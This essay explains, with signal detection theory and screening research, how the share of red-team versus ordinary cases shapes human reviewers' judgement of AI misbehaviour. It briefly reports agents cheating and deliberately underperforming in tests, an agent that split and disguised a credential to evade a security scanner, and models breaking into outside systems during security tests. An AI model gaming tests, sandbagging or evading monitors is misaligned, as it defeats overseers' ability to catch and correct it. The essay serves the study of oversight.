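# How the mix of red-team and ordinary cases shapes human judgement of AI misbehaviour

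## What do human reviewers of AI systems see?

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself improve the outcomes.

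Reviewers' judgement of an AI system depends partly on which cases they see. Someone who spends the week provoking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice and someone who lets an agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself) tidy up a website may be using the same model, but they will form very different impressions of it. The share of truly bad cases in a stream is its *prevalence*, or base rate. *Ordinary use* means what the system does in normal deployment, sampled without regard to whether anything went wrong. A *red-team case* is one that somebody produced by trying to make the system misbehave. Red-teaming, filtering and deliberately inserting bad cases can all raise prevalence above its level in ordinary use, producing an *enriched stream*.

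### Who reviews, and how the cases reach them

Red-teamers deliberately attack a system to find its failures, usually before release. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of the field, lists three kinds of red-teamer: subject experts, crowdworkers and automated methods, including language models. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do this work or closely related work, more than half of them with under a year's experience. One described colleagues dividing up an app each day, with each person attacking a different area. Another worked in a team of four at a social media platform, where each member watched a fixed list of keywords and discussion stayed within the lists.

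What red-teamers see depends on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from an open invitation to elicit bad behaviour from the model to a single named risk with its own subcategories, and the researchers conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. Some exercises also have different people write the prompts and judge the results, so the judge reads only what came of someone else's attempts to make the model fail. Red-team cases are not necessarily mostly failures, however. When Feffer and colleagues ran simulated attacks, their first prompts did not work on the target models, and they had to refine them with an automated attack method. Red-teamers also have to write harmful material as well as read it,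 a burden that *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) emphasises.

Transcript graders read the records of tests. A transcript contains the task, the agent's comments, the commands it issued and the results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, generates thousands of transcripts in its evaluations, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Reading them all is rarely practical, so people or software must select which ones to review, and that selection determines how often graders see misbehaviour. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI agents, published a collection of 10,919 transcripts, of which people had reviewed 2,690 by hand. In 1,676 of those, or 62%, the model showed a behaviour of concern, such as cheating on the task or deliberately underperforming. METR had told the model to misbehave in 1,505 of them. It found most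 of the others by looking for odd scores and for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and it warns that the frequency of its labels does not meaningfully measure the base rate.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the opposite worry, that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. Its staff built AI screeners, made them deliberately "overzealous" at first, and had people check what they flagged. These transcripts, too, contain a higher share of cheating than an ordinary sample, but reviewers also see a great many innocent ones that only look suspicious.

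Data labellers rate or compare a model's answers, and companies use the ratings in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The cases labellers see are the hardest to classify as ordinary or red-team, because a labeller who asks everyday questions sees something close to ordinary use, while one assigned to coax out dangerous answers is doing red-teaming.

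Analysts who triage flagged conversations see almost no typical ones, because a filter has already selected what reaches them. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity that went to human teams. That is at most about one in ten thousand. Many of the 1,000 came from staff who were red-teaming the agents, so the bad cases reached analysts partly because of the filter and partly because colleagues had tried to provoke them. Anthropic ran a larger search in 2026, after its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search ended with the same four incidents that the company already knew about.

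Users who approve an agent's actions see the cases closest to ordinary use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes agents that users can set to ask permission before using a tool or deleting a file. These requests arise from whatever the user wanted done, and nobody has selected them for being suspicious. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user grows complacent. The same user may also see a few cases that were selected for being suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may decide that the alarm was false and let the agent continue.

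Estimating the base rate of misbehaviour requires a fair sample across many users, which none of these people sees. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer by evaluating 8,600 transcripts of real coding-agent use to measure how often misbehaviour occurs.

### A thousand transcripts, ten of them bad

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 agent transcripts and 10 of them contain misbehaviour, a prevalence of 1%. A reviewer who knew this would start each transcript with a *prior*, or initial probability, of 1% that it contains misbehaviour. A reviewer who had just finished a red-team project in which half the cases were bad might start with a prior closer to 50%.

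Calling a bad transcript bad is a *hit*, calling a bad one good is a *miss*, and calling a good one bad is a *false alarm*. Here are invented results for the reviewer and for a more cautious colleague who reads the same transcripts.

| | Reviewer | Cautious colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 | 5 |
| Misses | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 7 |
| Good transcripts called good | 940 | 983 |

The reviewer flags 58 transcripts and is right about 8 of them, a *precision* of 14%. The colleague's precision is 42%, but the colleague misses half the bad transcripts. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because someone who passed all 1,000 transcripts unread would score 99%, higher than both the reviewer (94.8%) and the colleague (98.8%).

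The two readers are equally good at telling bad transcripts from good ones. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to the monitoring of AI systems, separates that ability from the willingness to call a transcript bad. In this framework, every transcript leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. Bad transcripts raise more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines *discrimination*, written d′, as the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reader cannot tell the groups apart. The *criterion* is the degree of suspicion at which the reader says "bad". A reader with a conservative criterion needs more evidence to say so than one with a liberal criterion. The best criterion depends on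 the prevalence of bad transcripts and on how serious each kind of error is.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the calculation for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer's rates of 80% and 5% become 0.84 and −1.64, a difference of about 2.5. The colleague's rates of 50% and 0.7% become 0 and −2.45, which is practically the same difference. Only the criterion differs. The usual index for it is minus half the sum of the two positions, which is 0.4 for the reviewer and 1.2 for the colleague. A higher value means a more conservative criterion.

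Ten bad cases are too few to estimate any of this precisely, since one more miss lowers the hit rate by ten percentage points. A reader who caught all ten would have an infinite d′. The standard correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the number of bad cases, which turns ten out of ten into 95%. It adjusts the false alarm rate in the same way.

In a red-team set of 1,000 cases, 500 of them bad, a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates would get 400 hits and 25 false alarms. Precision would rise from 14% to 94%, even though the reviewer had not improved.

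A reviewer's error rates may change in practice, and researchers have named several ways this happens. The *low-prevalence effect* is a rise in the share of bad transcripts missed when they are rare. For example, a reviewer might miss two in ten when half the pile is bad, but four in ten when only 1% is. In *prevalence-induced concept change*, the category widens as clear examples become rare, so a reviewer who seldom sees blatant sabotage starts to count clumsy shortcuts as sabotage. A *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection over time, so that the reviewer catches bad transcripts in the first hour but misses similar ones in the third. *Alarm fatigue* is a weaker response to alarms after many false ones. If a monitor reads the pile first and forwards 58 transcripts, 50 of them harmless, then after a few dozen the reviewer might open the next one late or barely look at it.

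*Trial-level feedback* means telling the reviewer after each transcript whether their verdict was right. Reviewers seldom get it in ordinary review, because nobody knows which ten transcripts are bad. A supervisor can work around this by adding *probes*, which are known bad cases used to sustain or measure detection, but adding 20 probes to this pile would nearly triple the prevalence of bad cases.

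### Belief, criterion and effort

Seeing a skewed mix of cases might change what a reviewer believes about AI in general, how they judge a single case, or how hard they look. These effects are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the others.

A reviewer's belief about an AI system is the answer they would give if asked how often it misbehaves. The test of this belief is *calibration*, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. If a well-calibrated reviewer gives each of 60 transcripts a 10% chance of being bad, about six should be bad. Vivid cases are weak evidence of how often a system misbehaves. Anthropic's alignment researchers write that the weight a compelling audit transcript deserves depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in deployment, and on whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. They add that differences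 in failure rates between models may partly reflect which setups the testers happened to find.

Reviewers apply their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before they call something misbehaviour, to the transcript they are reading. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that this criterion can shift without changing the usual scores. Studies of AI-assisted decisions tend to measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and neither shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

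A reviewer's effort includes how many pages they read, how many commands they inspect and how long they spend before deciding. Sterz and colleagues list sustained attention among their conditions for effective oversight, and give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Reviewers who skim a transcript miss evidence, which tends to lower discrimination. But they also miss innocent passages that might have looked suspicious, so false alarms can fall along with hits, as they do under a conservative criterion. Hit and false-alarm rates alone may not show whether a reviewer skimmed or used a conservative criterion, so a record of reading time helps.

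A reviewer can misjudge how often AI agents misbehave and still review individual cases well, or know the rate and review them badly. For example, a red-teamer might believe that a third of all agent sessions go wrong, a large overestimate for ordinary use, but still judge each transcript carefully and well. A user who knows that about one action in a hundred is harmful might approve all hundred without reading them.

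### Evidence from other kinds of screening

Most of the evidence on how prevalence changes judgement comes from other screening work, mainly radiology, airport security, alarm monitoring and training against phishing emails. Far fewer experiments have studied people who oversee AI.

Transcript graders read dozens of pages in which the fault may lie in the sequence of actions, whereas radiologists and baggage screeners search an image. OpenAI describes an agent that a security scanner had blocked for handling a login credential. The agent split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when the program ran. A reviewer approving one step at a time could find each step acceptable.

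Unlike a screener, who knows roughly what a knife looks like, reviewers of AI systems can also face kinds of bad cases that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI paused internal use of that model after failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. The definition of "bad" can also change. CAISI rewrote one security benchmark's rule against looking up additional information because the rule had forbidden things that CAISI's own staff considered reasonable, such as downloading the target's source code.

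Finally, a system's behaviour may change between versions. In a simulated replay of its most serious incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation generalises, but a reviewer who had learned how much to suspect the older model would bring the wrong prior to the newer ones.

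## How should judgement change when misbehaviour becomes rarer or more common?

A reviewer who moves from a red-team project to ordinary use should draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose misbehaving agents delete log files 20 times as often as well-behaved ones. If half the agents in a red-team set are misbehaving, an agent that deletes a log file has a 95% chance of being one of them. In ordinary use, where 1% of agents are misbehaving, the chance is only 17%.

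Both figures come from Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, here 20, is how many times likelier the evidence is in a bad case than in a good one. At a prevalence of 50%, this evidence raises the odds that a transcript is bad from 1:1 to 20:1. At a prevalence of 1%, it raises them from 1:99 to 20:99. A reviewer would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to consider the transcript as likely bad as good.

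### The best threshold

In signal detection theory, this rule becomes a threshold on suspicion. The simplest version, the equal-variance model, assumes that reviewers' suspicion of good cases is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their suspicion of bad cases has the same distribution but with a mean of d′. The likelihood ratio at a suspicion level x is then e^(d′x − d′²/2). This ratio rises with x, so a reviewer can flag the cases with the highest ratios by flagging everything above some level of suspicion.

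Where to put that level depends on the costs. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability that the case is bad, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is good, times the cost of a false alarm. Combined with Bayes' rule, this means flagging whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. Setting the likelihood ratio equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold:

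x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves, and the second moves the threshold up when bad cases are rare and down when misses are costly. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same result but measure the threshold from the midpoint, so their version has only the second term. They define the cost of a miss as how much worse it is than a hit, and the cost of a false alarm as how much worse it is than correctly passing a good case. They also warn against calling a criterion optimal without naming the goal, which here is the lowest total cost.

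Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who reads 10,000 cases.

| | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% bad, equal costs | 1.0 | 4,207 | 793 | 793 | 84% |
| 1% bad, equal costs | 3.3 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 67% |
| 1% bad, a miss costs 99 times as much | 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |

When half the cases are bad and both kinds of error are equally serious, β is 1 and the threshold sits at the midpoint. The reviewer catches 84% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 16% of the good ones. When only 1% are bad, β rises to 99 and the threshold to 3.3, and the same reviewer should catch only about 10% of the bad cases. Over 10,000 cases, the new threshold produces 95 errors, while the old one would produce 1,587, nearly all of them false alarms.

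Someone who misses more bad cases as they become rarer is therefore not necessarily irrational, and may be doing exactly what the formula recommends. The direction of this change fits the results of laboratory searches, where rarity mainly shifts the criterion and leaves discrimination unchanged (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). People may even shift the criterion too little. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, participants shifted their criteria in the right direction, but not far enough to maximise their earnings.

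This effect is stronger for less able reviewers, because the second term of the formula divides by d′. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 should catch about half the bad cases. One with a d′ of 1 should catch practically none, because the evidence in a transcript would almost never be strong enough to outweigh the odds. Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms, so a reviewer who wants fewer of both has to get better at telling the cases apart.

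### What a miss costs

The defence of missing rare cases holds only if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, which is seldom a reasonable assumption for AI misbehaviour. A false alarm may waste a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a miss may let an agent leak a password. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the 99-to-1 odds, so β returns to 1 and the threshold to the midpoint. The reviewer then finds 84 of the 100 bad cases but also raises about 1,571 false alarms.

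Nineteen out of twenty flags are now wrong, but this is still the right policy. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the reviewer's errors add up to about 3,100 units. The total would be about 8,900 with the strict threshold of 3.3, and 9,900 if the reviewer passed everything unread. With errors weighted this way, the reviewer who catches 10% is making a serious mistake, though they would be right if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

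In breast cancer screening, the value of detecting a cancer may roughly offset its rarity. *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2013) took the threshold that radiologists used in a large trial, assumed it was the best one, and worked out how valuable a detection would have to be for that to be true. Its preferred estimate was that detecting a cancer is worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman, though other analyses gave values from 66 to 227. Only 0.59% of the women had cancer, which is odds of about 168 to 1 against, close to the preferred estimate of 162. The method cannot show that the radiologists' threshold was right, because it assumes so.

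A reviewer's threshold implies a view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. One reader of the 1,000 transcripts had 8 hits and 50 false alarms, while a more cautious colleague had 5 hits and 7 false alarms. The first reader's threshold is best if a miss is about 37 times as bad as a false alarm, and the colleague's is best if it is about 5 times as bad. We can't say which reviewer is better without first deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

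In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) studied where to set the threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal in a working Dutch screening programme. During their normal work, 21 radiologists scored their suspicion of each mammogram. Of 40,829 readings, 315 involved a cancer. The radiologists called 921 readings abnormal and caught 236 of the cancers, a hit rate of 75% and a precision of 26%. The researchers used the suspicion scores to estimate the effect of other thresholds. Calling one percentage point more of the readings abnormal would find another 0.29 cancers per 1,000 readings, with about 33 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Calling one point fewer abnormal would miss another 0.65 cancers per 1,000 readings and avoid only about 14 false alarms for each extra cancer missed.

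Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists are at about the right place, because the curve bends there. But whether they should stay there also depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Staying makes sense if a miss is as bad as somewhere between 14 and 33 false alarms. If it is as bad as 162, the earlier estimate, then finding one more cancer would easily justify 33 more false alarms. The researchers call the choice of range "a matter of policy", and policies differ between countries. The Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women for further tests, while two American studies put the best rate at 7–9% and 12–14%. Dutch radiologists recalled about 1% until a 2005 simulation suggested that they were missing too many cancers, which led to advice to double the rate. In Britain, one analysis recommended 4.6–7% for a woman's first screen and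 2.6–4% for later ones.

Some misses also do more harm than others. Suppose 98 out of 100 bad transcripts are clumsy shortcuts, each as harmful to miss as a false alarm, and the other two are break-ins, each 4,900 times as harmful to miss. The average miss is then about 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. The two break-ins therefore largely determine the right threshold for all 100 transcripts, at least if they look no more suspicious than the shortcuts. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explore this kind of variation with the example of a commuter who looks at the sky before deciding whether to cycle and may get caught in a drizzle or a downpour. They add that people in experiments do not easily adapt their threshold to the payoffs. Telling reviewers that misses are very harmful may therefore not be enough to move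 their thresholds to the right place.

### Red-team cases and ordinary cases

The formula also needs a value for p, and a reviewer who has worked on both red-team and ordinary cases can easily use the wrong value. A reviewer who starts with no idea how often a system misbehaves might treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n cases, k of them bad, this reviewer should estimate the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

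The reviewer sees 200 red-team cases, of which 100 are bad, and then 2,000 ordinary ones, of which 2 are bad. If we add one bad and one good case to each count to allow for small samples, pooling everything gives a rate of 103/2,202, or about 4.7%, while using only the ordinary cases gives 3/2,002, or about 0.15%. The pooled figure is too high for ordinary use by a factor of 31, and far too low for red-teaming, where the rate is about 50%. Even allowing for the uncertainty of an estimate based on two bad cases, the ordinary rate is unlikely to be above 0.4%.

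The pooled estimate improves only slowly as the reviewer reads more ordinary cases. If one in a thousand of those cases is bad, the reviewer would have to read about 50,000 of them before the estimate fell to 0.3%.

The mistake would lead to far too many false alarms. For example, a reviewer with the same d′ of 2, for whom a miss is still as bad as 99 false alarms, might judge 10,000 more ordinary cases, 15 of them bad. With the pooled estimate, the best threshold appears to be 0.2, and the reviewer catches 14 of the 15 bad cases but wrongly flags about 4,160 good ones. With the separate estimate, the best threshold is just under 2, and the reviewer catches 8 and wrongly flags about 250. Pooling therefore catches six more bad cases but adds about 3,900 false alarms, roughly 600 for each extra catch, when a catch justifies only 99.

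Pooling fails because the two streams measure different things. The red-team rate is the chance that a system misbehaves when these particular people, with their skill and patience, try to make it do so. It depends on how hard they try. If each attack has a 1% chance of working and a team makes 100 independent attempts at every task, it will succeed at least once on 63% of the tasks. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often anybody attacks at all:

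ordinary rate = a × (rate under attack) + (1 − a) × (rate without attack)

Here a is the share of ordinary sessions in which somebody attacks the system. If one session in a thousand involves an attack as good as the red team's, and half of those attacks succeed, attacks add 0.05 percentage points to the ordinary rate. Red-teaming estimates the rate under attack, but gives no information about a and little about what the system does when nobody provokes it.

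Red-team cases are still useful when they are kept separate from ordinary ones. They show which failures are possible and how bad they can get, which helps in judging how much harm a missed failure could do. They may also expose a flaw that ordinary requests could trigger. That would be a reason to raise the estimated rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use somewhat, but not to count each red-team failure as if it had happened there.

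A high prior is sometimes correct. An analyst who reads only flagged conversations should start from the filter's precision, which is 14% if the filter has the same record as the reader who had 8 hits and 50 false alarms. The analyst must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the filter flagged a conversation for containing the word "exploit", the 14% already accounts for that word, so finding it in the text should not raise the analyst's suspicion further.

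Users whose agents are exposed to attack should also start with a high prior for misbehaviour. If an agent reads emails from strangers, any of which might contain hidden instructions for it, its user faces a rate of misbehaviour closer to the red-team rate than someone whose agent only tidies their own files. The right prior depends on how a case reached the reviewer, so reviewers need to know whether a transcript came from a red team, a filter or a random sample in order to judge it.

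### How hard to look

Reviewers also choose how much evidence to collect. Reading every line of a transcript takes time, and if errors are rare enough, catching them isn't worth that time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how rare errors must be for this to hold for people who check AI-written drafts.

In the simplest case, a brief contains nine figures. Each takes 3 minutes to check, or 27 minutes in total, and an error that slips through wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking all the figures saves time on average when the chance that the draft contains an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. A reviewer who believes this chance is 2% should send the draft on unchecked.

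In Lijo's general model, the reviewer commits to checking a draft for V minutes and does not stop early on finding an error. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in that time is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If a missed error costs c minutes and repairing a found one costs R, checking pays only when the error rate q is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

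Above that rate, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is about 0.85%. A reviewer facing a 10% error rate should check each draft for about 12 minutes and will miss 8% of the errors. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer should check for less than a minute and will miss 85% of them. The miss rate rises because the reviewer spends less time checking, even if their criterion never changes. This is a second way a sensible person might miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, and like the first, it depends on how much harm a miss does. Lijo notes that this harm often falls on someone other than the reviewer, who may then have good reasons of their own to check too little.

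In this model, underestimating the error rate loses more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes drafts are ten times more reliable than they are loses about 34 minutes per draft, including the later time lost to missed errors, provided the true rate is high enough that they still check at all. A reviewer who believes drafts are ten times less reliable than they are loses only about 7 minutes. The reviewer who pooled the two streams overestimates the rate for ordinary cases, which is the less harmful mistake. Acting on 4.7% when the true rate is 0.15%, they would spend eight and a half minutes on each ordinary case when they should spend none, a net loss of nearly eight minutes. A reviewer who applied the ordinary rate of 0.15% to a stream where half the cases are bad would check nothing and lose about 270 minutes per case.

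This is a reason to lean towards suspicion when the rate is uncertain. A reviewer needs evidence from the same kind of task to justify not checking. Lijo calculates that it takes about 3/q† audited drafts with no errors, or 352 in the example, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q†. The model is simple and assumes at most one important error per draft and no false alarms, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact number of minutes it estimates.

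Lijo tested part of it in a small experiment on an AI reviewer rather than on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked briefs against company filings. Its instructions included the costs from the nine-figure example. When it had the true error rate, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At 2% it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, at 5% it checked every line in just over half, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

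The experiment then gave the model a false prior, telling it that 3% of the drafts contained an error when 30% did. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The false prior let errors through only because the model checked less, since it corrected every error that its lookups exposed. Warning the model to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and still checked nothing.

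A model that follows instructions about how bad each outcome is provides only weak evidence about people, who get bored, seldom know the error rate and rarely have such instructions. The experiment also included almost no errors at the lowest error rates, and Lijo says it therefore has no bearing on the low-prevalence effect in human search.

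## Why do people miss rare targets?

The standard demonstration of the low-prevalence effect is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, which the researchers wanted to look overlapping and ambiguous, like an X-ray (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Fleck and Mitroff, who later challenged the result, report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. False alarms were less common when tools were rarer.

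Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first attributed the misses to haste. After a long run of pictures with no tool, people gave up on each new picture sooner, often in less time than they would need, on average, to find a tool. Fleck and Mitroff saw a similar pattern. People in their experiment answered about a quarter of a second faster in the trials before a miss than in those before a hit.

But haste may not explain all the misses. In a follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for very fast answers. People slowed down, but their miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the penalty may have been a poor test of whether haste causes misses, because people had to monitor their own speed as a second task and could avoid a ticket by waiting before they began to search.

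### Two thresholds

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposed that rarity changes both how people decide whether each object is a target and when they decide to stop searching.

Suppose a screener is looking for a knife in an X-ray of a bag. The screener attends to one object at a time and judges how much it looks like a knife. If the resemblance exceeds the screener's criterion, the screener answers "present" and stops searching. Otherwise, the screener moves on to another object, and continues until the search reaches the *quitting threshold*, the point at which the screener gives up and answers "absent".

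When knives are rare, the screener's criterion rises and their quitting threshold falls. The higher criterion may lead them to look straight at a half-hidden blade and take it for a ruler, and the lower quitting threshold may lead them to stop searching before they reach it. Both changes also reduce false alarms.

Wolfe reports that when targets are very common, people miss fewer of them, raise more false alarms, and search for longer before answering "absent". The longer search makes sense, because if nearly every bag contains a knife, finding none suggests that they have overlooked it. A reviewer working through a red-team set in which most transcripts are bad might likewise reread a clean transcript until an innocent command starts to look wrong.

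Response times are the main evidence for a separate quitting threshold. Wolfe and Van Wert found that the time people took to answer "absent" rose and fell with prevalence, while the time they took to report a target did not. They concluded that a change in one overall criterion could not explain their results.

Eye-tracking can show whether a screener never looked at a threat or looked at it but failed to recognise it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between these two kinds of miss. Wolfe describes a similar classification in radiology. In a "search" error, the radiologist's eyes never land on the tumour. In a "recognition" error, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In a "decision" error, the radiologist examines it at length but still dismisses it. Researchers have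 traditionally found the three about equally common, so extra searching time would directly address only about a third of these misses.

Search errors may account for a larger share of misses when the material is long. This seems to be true of radiologists when they scroll through a scan of hundreds of slices rather than view a single image. Wolfe suggests that people may overestimate how much of the scan they have covered. A grader scrolling through dozens of pages of an agent's commands could easily make the same mistake. A user approving one short command at a time has much less to search, and the criterion probably matters more.

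### How large the effect is

The best estimate of the low-prevalence effect comes from the 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which combines 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect compares searches in which 1–30% of the images contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides it by the standard deviation among participants.

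People were more conservative when targets were rare. The average effect on the criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is negative because the researchers subtracted the rare condition from the common one. If people's criteria follow a normal distribution, a typical person searching for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones. Discrimination did not change reliably (average g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

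The size of the shift varied a great deal. The researchers predict that a new study would most likely find a value somewhere between −3.50 and −0.10, which ranges from an enormous shift to almost none. Two features of the experiments helped to explain the variation:

- **Feedback.** When people learned after every trial whether they had been right, the shift was larger by about 0.97, although the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86.
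- **The gap in prevalence.** Each extra percentage point between the two conditions added about 0.054 to the shift. Against a baseline of 50%, making targets appear in 5% of images instead of 25% would therefore add about 1.1.

The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers), between kinds of image, or with time limits. However, an earlier, smaller meta-analysis from 2017 found a weaker effect for simulated luggage.

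The direction of the shift is much better established than its size, and −1.80 may be too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely cause, and they point out that a few unpublished null results would not reverse so strong an effect. But they could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified, because the others lacked the necessary data.

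The meta-analysis also has little data on the prevalences that matter most for AI review. Most of its rare conditions had targets in 2–5% of images, and very few went below 1%. The best threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% should matter about as much as one from 10% to 1%. Extending the meta-analysis's straight line to lower prevalences would instead suggest that the fall from 1% to 0.1% hardly matters, because the gap grows by less than one percentage point.

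The stable discrimination is puzzling, because stopping the search sooner ought to lower it. In *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, Kundel (2000) suggests why the usual calculation might hide such a loss. Across 12 studies of lung cancer detection, the calculated discrimination (d′) was 3.9 at low prevalence and 1.4 at high prevalence, which would mean that radiologists were far better at detecting cancer when it was rare. Kundel suspected that the formula wrongly assumes that radiologists' suspicion varies as much among cases with cancer as among cases without it.

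Suppose instead that suspicion is about 1.7 times as spread out among bad cases, which roughly matches Kundel's estimate. The usual formula then gives

calculated d′ = 0.6μ + 0.4x

where μ is the true distance between the two averages and x is the reader's threshold, both in standard deviations of the good cases. A reader who raises the threshold by one standard deviation appears to gain 0.4 of d′ without seeing anything better. This can't account for the whole gap between 1.4 and 3.9, which would require the threshold to move by more than six standard deviations, so the 12 studies must have differed in other ways too. But it could conceal a modest loss of discrimination from hasty searching.

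### Learning that targets are rare

The effect of feedback is clearest in experiments on driving hazards. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Each driver did one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. Different groups of 16 drivers received different feedback.

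| Feedback | Hazards missed at 50% prevalence | Hazards missed at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18% | 40% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16% | 26% |
| None after individual clips | 24% | 27% |

When targets were rare and drivers got feedback after every clip, misses more than doubled and false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Drivers became more reluctant to report a target (the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) barely changed. Early quitting is an unlikely cause of the misses, because every clip ended after a third of a second whatever the driver did. Without feedback on individual clips, prevalence had no reliable effect.

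When prevalence fell from 50% to 4%, these drivers raised their criterion by 0.75, a little over half the increase that the formula for the best threshold gives. With a d′ of about 2.4, that increase is ln(24)/2.4, or 1.3. How bad each error is does not affect this comparison, because it shifts the best criterion by the same amount at both prevalences. The drivers were still too strict for a real road, where missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking unnecessarily.

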